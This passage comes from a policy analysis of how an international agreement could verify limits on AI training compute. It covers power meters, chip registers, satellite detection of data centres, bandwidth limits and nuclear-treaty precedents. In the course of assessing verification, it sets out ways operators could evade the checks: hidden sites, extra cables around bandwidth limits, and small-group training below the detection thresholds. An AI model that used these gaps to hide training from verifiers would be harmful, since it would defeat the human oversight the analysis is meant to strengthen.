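Missing chip-hours are harder to deal with than missing nuclear material. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous result by taking the facility's inventory again, which is slow and expensive but can settle the matter. A verifier can't go back and count last month's computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector can measure how enriched a plant's uranium is, but the machines in a data center carry no physical trace of whether their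 past computations were permitted. If a meter fails for a week and there is no second record, the verifier may never know what happened. A model trained with the missing chip-hours is also easier to hide than nuclear material, since it is a file that fits on a few storage drives.

IAEA inspectors can also take samples from surfaces and soil, which may contain traces of material that a state never declared. Computation has no equivalent to this sampling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA's combination of accounting, inspections, cameras, sampling and satellite images with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. These cases support using several kinds of evidence, but they don't show that accounting alone would have been enough.

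Krawec thinks the most useful lesson is how the IAEA compares what a state reports, what IAEA inspectors find, and what the agency learns elsewhere, including from news reports and other governments. For a data center, the three kinds of information could be the chip register and declarations, the meter readings and re-runs, and satellite images or intelligence.

### Chips that nobody declared

This accounting covers only declared facilities. To find chips elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. Advances in distributed training could let many small sites work as one, while a few companies dominate AI chip production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced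 lithography machines.

Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a declared site. A chip that left the factory but never appeared on a register would count as missing. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their lives, until they are destroyed.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, a million chips in one place would perform 10^24 operations in 42 minutes, and 10,000 at a hidden site would take about three days. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing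 where it is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

Satellite images can help find large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which a program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW from satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

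The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about finding unknown sites this way. It finds that ordinary satellite photographs are better suited to following construction at a known location and cannot show chips inside a building. Estimates based on the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW.

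Images can still help check declared sites. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. At a metered site, a similar photograph could alert inspectors to generators the operator had not declared.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. But an operator could hide the chips underground or in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They expect that as violations require less computing, detection of hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

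Intelligence agencies and informants would have to fill some of that gap. Builders, suppliers and maintenance staff may know about a data center that satellites cannot identify. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. An AI agreement would probably depend on those agencies too.

### Measuring or limiting the network

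Within declared sites, a verifier could monitor the data passing between chips instead of their electricity use. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy a random sample of this traffic. Trusted machines would then re-run some of the instructions in the sample and check that they belong to the declared work. A tap could record the program a group of chips was running, which is much more direct evidence than a meter reading showing that the chips were busy.

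Taps are hard to use because of the amount of data. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes a second at each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between chips inside a server is faster still, and tapping it would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from sampled traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. Taps also risk exposing more of the operator's secrets than a site meter does, and operators may encrypt the traffic.

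Limiting the network may be simpler than monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart call limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between groups of chips, "especially promising", but expect that classifying work by its power use will probably be difficult. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to anything else, so the group can serve users but can't usefully join a larger training run.

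By a rough calculation, limiting the connection between groups of chips to 1 gigabit a second would slow ordinary training far more than it would slow serving users. In training a model with 100 billion parameters, each group might have to send about 200 gigabytes of results after every step, which would take about 27 minutes. A group producing 100,000 words or word pieces a second for users, at four bytes each, would use only about 0.3% of the connection. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any of the operator's code.

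For a pause that allows inference, a bandwidth limit has a considerable advantage over metering because it makes large training runs impractical from the start. A meter can at best detect forbidden training already under way, and only if the operator hasn't disguised it well enough. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on bandwidth or communication delays.

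However, the limit doesn't prevent training inside a group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 operations, but only 23 days to perform 10^23, so an operator could exceed the draft's limit for post-training without using the slow connection. Such a run takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which is too little to notice in the monthly accounts. Meters on the racks would be more likely to detect it, because the 128 chips fill only four racks and the training would account for most of the power used there.

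Better training methods could also weaken the limit. If groups had to exchange results only once every few hundred steps, a delay of 27 minutes might be tolerable. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification, so the technical body would probably have to tighten the limit over time.

An operator could also defeat a tap or a bandwidth limit by running an extra data cable between groups of chips. The chips would still draw power while they trained, and if they worked in sync, a meter on the supply cable could detect their power use rising and falling together. Bandwidth limits look like the better main safeguard for a training pause, with power meters to catch operators who get around them.

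## Would states accept the meters, and how would a disputed reading be settled?

No state is known to have let a rival meter its data centers. Earlier treaties give some idea of whether one would, because they show what monitoring the parties accepted and how they argued over unclear readings. The longest of these arguments was over the size of underground nuclear explosions and took most of the 1980s to settle.

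### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in July 1974, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits, so verification probably had little to do with the choice.

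Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known size and the bias correction allows for the rock under the test site. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakened them less, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. An analyst who left out the correction would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(bias ÷ B).

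That factor could be large. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With the same error, a 40-kiloton Soviet test would have looked like one of 150 kilotons.

During the 1980s the American government described Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as "likely". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated them as fact. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the geology. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but no more of them than random error would explain. Even an unbiased estimate of a test exactly at the limit will come out too high about half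 the time.

As a remedy, the treaty required the two countries to exchange technical data, including the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off, so it did not take place until June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty's limit took effect.

Some American critics wanted to measure yields at the test site instead. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American technique, CORRTEX, as an alternative to remote seismic estimates, which it calls too inaccurate. CORRTEX measures how fast the underground shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments then agreed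 to compare their methods on one explosion at each country's test site. The Nevada explosion took place on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet one, near Semipalatinsk, was due to follow in September, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The governments then negotiated a protocol that allowed on-site measurement, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification in September 1990.

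Energy per operation causes a similar problem for a compute cap, because it depends on site conditions that an outsider may not know. The parties could hold their own joint experiment, running known jobs at one data center in each country with both sides' meters attached and comparing the results. They would be wise to do this before ratification, so that a stalled vote could not delay the calibration for twelve years.

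A joint experiment would settle less about data centers than it did about bombs. The rock under a test site stays the same, but an operator can change a chip's clock speed, number format and data at any moment. Nuclear tests were also less frequent. The two countries carried out about 500 in the 14 years before ratification, or roughly 36 a year, while the example site could complete a training run of 10^24 operations every ten hours. A slightly oversized explosion gave little military advantage, because both sides were free to test larger warheads until the limit took effect in 1976, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a single AI violation could be catastrophic.

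Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had more to do with disagreement in Washington about whether to limit testing at all than with real doubts about verification. They were not neutral, since they favored further limits, but the history supports them. The American government complained about uncertain yields while putting off the step that would have given it better data. A more accurate electricity meter would likewise not end a dispute that a government had reasons to prolong.

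### Power monitors at research reactors

The IAEA already meters some declared nuclear sites to check their output. A research reactor can turn uranium into plutonium, and it can make more at higher power. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm wrote in *Safeguards at research reactors* in the mid-1990s that a reactor producing less than about 25 megawatts of heat could not make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year. The IAEA treats that amount as potentially enough for a bomb, and it applies extra checks to reactors above that power.

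The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes one of the instruments for these checks. The instrument measures the temperature and flow of water in the reactor's main cooling loop, calculates the energy produced, and shows whether this agrees with the declared power. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, explain that an operator might secretly run a reactor above its official rating or for more hours than declared. A reliable power record sets an upper bound on the plutonium the reactor could have made. A verifier would use a data center's meter in much the same way, to set an upper bound on the center's computation.

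The bound is far more useful for reactors than for data centers. A 25-megawatt reactor running for a year produces 9,125 megawatt-days of heat, so the IAEA's threshold implies at most about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. At the example site, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 41 megawatt-days of electricity, which a data center could use over a year by drawing an average of 0.11 megawatts.

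| | Research reactor | Data center at the example's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that causes concern | 8 kg of plutonium | 10^24 operations |
| Energy needed | About 9,100 megawatt-days | About 41 megawatt-days |
| Average power needed to produce it in a year | 25 MW | 0.11 MW |

The IAEA's threshold excluded all but about ten of the roughly 180 research reactors and similar facilities it safeguarded in the mid-1990s. The equivalent threshold for data centers would exclude almost none of the large ones. Measured energy also indicates a reactor's activity more consistently than a data center's, because each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, whereas energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 on a single chip.

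Power monitoring doesn't catch small-scale misuse of reactors either. Reid and colleagues list six states whose breaches of their safeguards agreements reached the UN Security Council between 1991 and 2010: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Many of these cases involved research reactors, including their use to irradiate undeclared samples for laboratory experiments with plutonium. Inspectors often found out long afterwards. Producing a few grams of plutonium takes little of a reactor's power, just as a post-training run of 10^23 operations takes little of a large data center's.

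These monitors show that states will accept outside instruments on a working facility. The IAEA applied safeguards at around 150 facilities with research reactors in 2018, although it has power monitors at only a few of the most powerful. But Reid and colleagues count more than 125 other research reactors and similar facilities outside this system, in the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Israel and North Korea. The United States and China, which would lead an AI agreement, have therefore kept many of their own reactors out of a system that other states accept. Metering by an international body in a state without nuclear weapons is a weak precedent for American and Chinese officials metering each other's data centers.

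### Factory gates, cameras and seals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for monitoring between rivals. According to Scher and colleagues, it allowed inspections of designated American and Soviet facilities for thirteen years, including continuous checks of vehicles at missile factory gates. Inspectors had to stay outside the factories, which made the arrangement easier to accept.

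Like gate inspections at a missile factory, a meter on a data center's supply cable stays at the edge of the site. But a missile had to leave the factory in a large vehicle, whereas an operator can send a trained model out over a network cable. Gate inspections would work better for tracking chips than trained models, because an operator moving a thousand H100s would need to get more than a hundred servers past the gate.

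The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) is a useful precedent because two rivals agreed to share detailed records about some of their most important weapons. Each side had to hand over almost all the telemetry from its missile tests (the measurements a missile transmits in flight), along with any equipment and information needed to read it. However, a data center's power log would cover every hour of a company's business rather than a single test flight.

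The IAEA's cameras and seals show that remote monitoring can work on a large scale. Its equipment guide listed about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites around 2011, and Scher and colleagues cite a later figure of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Some seals send a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second and record every opening. A similar seal on an electrical panel would show when somebody opened it, though inspectors would still have to find out why.

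According to the guide, cameras work best in storage areas where little happens. They would suit a data center that is switched off, but in a working one they would miss an operator switching a chip from inference to training, because nothing visible moves. Cameras and seals would therefore help most with shutdowns and with chips that leave a site, and much less with limits on what running chips may do.

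### Objections to foreign meters

States could object on sovereignty grounds to foreign officials working inside their private companies. Governments already place their own officials in companies. Scher and colleagues point out that each American commercial nuclear plant has two resident federal inspectors, and that meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless inspectors are present. Those inspectors work for the company's own government, so these examples are more useful for answering a company's objection than a country's. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more relevant because it lets any member request an inspection of any facility in another member's territory. Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, also accepts IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

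Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision in return for accepting inspectors, while sales of chips to outsiders would normally be refused. This would be a strong incentive for countries that import their chips. It would matter less to a country that expected to make its own, and China has an emerging domestic chip industry.

Military and intelligence sites are a harder case. Some intelligence agencies may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI. The draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and use more automated instruments instead. But under Article VII the technical body must also consider how likely a site is to be used for AI. At a large military AI center, that likelihood would call for more monitoring even though the site's sensitivity would call for less.

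Scher and colleagues concede that these differences could weaken the agreement if parties saw them as unfair. Requiring the same degree of assurance everywhere, while letting the methods vary, might help. For example, the agreement could require every site the size of the example to keep its unexplained use below 700,000 chip-hours a month, the amount needed for one run of 10^24 operations. A military site that refused visits could meet the standard by switching off more chips, or by accepting slow connections between small groups of them. A shared limit would give governments a specific figure to argue about, though they would still have to trust that the methods were equally reliable.

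Companies will worry about trade secrets. Careful meter design can limit what inspectors learn, but the draft's rules on sharing information would undo some of that protection. Under Article X, inspectors in a special inspection may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, yet the technical body must give the United States and China all its monitoring data, unfiltered, including the power logs of a French or Japanese company. This is another reason to keep detailed logs at the site and release only test results.

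Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Much of that cost would come from the limits on training, not from the meters. But disputes over readings could be expensive, because Article VII requires operators to power down chips whose use nobody can verify. The example site's chips cost about $2.1 billion. If their useful life is four years, each idle day wastes about $1.4 million. A two-week shutdown would waste about $20 million, almost as much as a monitoring budget of 1% of the chips' price. Industry therefore has good reason to insist on quick decisions and on shutting down only the racks in question.

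Smaller countries may object that they would have to accept inspections without a vote on the Executive Council, where only the United States and China would sit at first. The nonproliferation treaty also gives its members unequal rights, yet it has lasted since 1970 and gained 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Losing members who felt cheated would do more harm to an AI agreement meant to prevent even one violation.

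### How often honest sites would look suspicious

Even a very good test will raise false alarms if inspectors use it at enough sites. Suppose an agreement covers 300 data centers, all of them compliant, and applies one test a day to each. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

300 × 365 × false-alarm rate

| False-alarm rate per site per day | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,095 |
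| 0.15% | 164 |
| 0.01% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 1 |

The 0.15% rate comes from the simulations of training detection by Kimpson and colleagues, in which compliant sites raised three alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, inspectors would have to explain a new false alarm roughly every two days. If half the sites were in one country, that country would have about 82 false alarms a year. The draft would allow at most 20 special inspections a year in any one country, so most alarms would have to be resolved without one.

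Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more real training through. The verifier could instead keep the threshold and wait for a second alarm. If false alarms on different days are independent, the chance that a compliant site raises at least two in a given week is about

21 × 0.0015² ≈ 0.00005

where 21 is the number of ways to choose two days out of seven. Across 300 sites and 52 weeks, that comes to about 0.7 cases a year, compared with 164 single alarms.

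However, short training runs would usually escape detection. Kimpson and colleagues detected 87% of simulated runs within a day when the operator used the most effective disguise in the study. The table assumes this rate applies to each day separately.

| Length of forbidden training | Chance of at least one alarm | Chance of at least two alarms in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 87% | 1% |
| 2 days | 98% | 76% |
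| 3 days | 99.8% | 95% |
| 7 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At full load the example site could exceed the draft's compute limit in less than a day, so the two-alarm rule alone would be far too slow there. It would work better with a higher limit. A sensible compromise is to respond to every alarm with a small step, such as requesting the day's logs, and to save formal accusations for repeated alarms. Suppose three sites each trained illegally for a week during the year. Only about 2% of formal cases would involve real violations if inspectors opened one after every alarm, compared with about 80% if they waited for a second alarm.

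These figures are optimistic because alarms at one site are often related. A meter that reads 1% too high will do so every day, and a site whose lawful work has a regular rhythm may look as if it is training every day. A disguise that works one day will probably work the next. Repeating the test would not help in these cases, so the verifier would need a different kind of evidence, such as a second meter, a heat measurement or a re-run of the declared work. The IAEA similarly often uses two independent devices for nuclear material that is hard to reach, so that one fault or trick cannot defeat both.

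Negotiators could also agree in advance to excuse small breaches. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year because nobody could predict the exact yield of a test. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. A similar clause would suit a limit on a site's power, where a faulty cooling system might push a site limited to 20 MW up to 20.3 MW for an hour. Such a clause would be risky for a ban on training above 10^24 operations, since even one excused run might matter.

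### What follows an odd reading

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines for disputes, but a large data center can do a lot of computing before those deadlines pass.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Computing at the example site in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | 3.6 × 10^24 operations |
| It provides an explanation | 5 days | 1.2 × 10^25 operations |
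| The technical body gathers more evidence | None | |
| Inspectors enter, if the Executive Council agrees | 24 hours after the Council's decision | 2.4 × 10^24 operations |
| The Executive Council makes a finding | None | |

Most odd readings should not reach the first of these steps. The technical body could check the meter, ask the operator what happened, and re-run some of the work declared for those hours. If a failed job or a new cooling pump explains the reading, it can close the matter.

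If it does not, any state in the agreement can raise a formal concern under Article XI by notifying the state where the site is located, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The deadline for an explanation is five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it might need to be even shorter. In five days, the example site could do twelve times the computing that the draft allows for a training run. The technical body might therefore need to restrict the suspicious racks while it waits, for instance by slowing the connections between them.

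Operators also need to keep their records until the dispute is over. If another state took a week to notice a problem and the accused state then had five days to reply, deleting the records after a few days to protect users' data could be too soon. Keeping them for several weeks, and longer after an alarm, would be safer.

The next step would be closer metering. Article VII lets the technical body change its verification methods, so it could add meters to the racks where the odd reading came from, or station inspectors beside them. If it still could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to power the chips down. Closer metering can show whether the suspicious activity is continuing, but not what the chips did before the new meters arrived, so the logs are important for that earlier period.

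A state can also ask for a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. Article X requires credible information and the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. The state being inspected must then grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors.

Inspectors would already have access to ordinary declared sites, so challenge inspections would matter most for undeclared buildings and closed areas of sensitive sites. Inspectors might find an unmetered generator, a hidden cable or chips missing from the register. They would have more trouble proving that a forbidden training run had happened, because the operator would have had at least a day to delete files or send them elsewhere. Cutting the site's outside network connection during the 24 hours would make sending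 files harder, but it would also interrupt any service running there.

The Executive Council then decides whether there was a violation. It can order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware.

This procedure is weak because the United States and China can each block it. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could refuse a challenge inspection on its own territory and presumably prevent a finding against itself. Either could also veto an order from the technical body to power down its chips. The other country would still receive all the monitoring data, and Article XII would let it take protective actions on its own judgment if it had credible evidence. The Council would review those actions, but possibly only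 afterward. An unresolved meter reading could therefore lead fairly directly to a confrontation between the two governments. It would be safer if a challenge inspection went ahead unless both members voted to stop it.

It would also help if the Council could reach conclusions between guilt and innocence, as the IAEA routinely does. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with its most extensive inspection rules. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. The Council could similarly report that a site's declared work was genuine but that some of its chip use remained unexplained. The site would then get closer metering without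 anyone having to accuse its government of cheating.

Refusing to cooperate deserves a firmer response. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, and could define the refusal itself as a breach of procedure. An operator who blocked access to a meter or destroyed a log would then have broken the rules regardless of what the chips had been doing. Inspectors could prove such a breach without using power readings to estimate how many operations the chips had performed.
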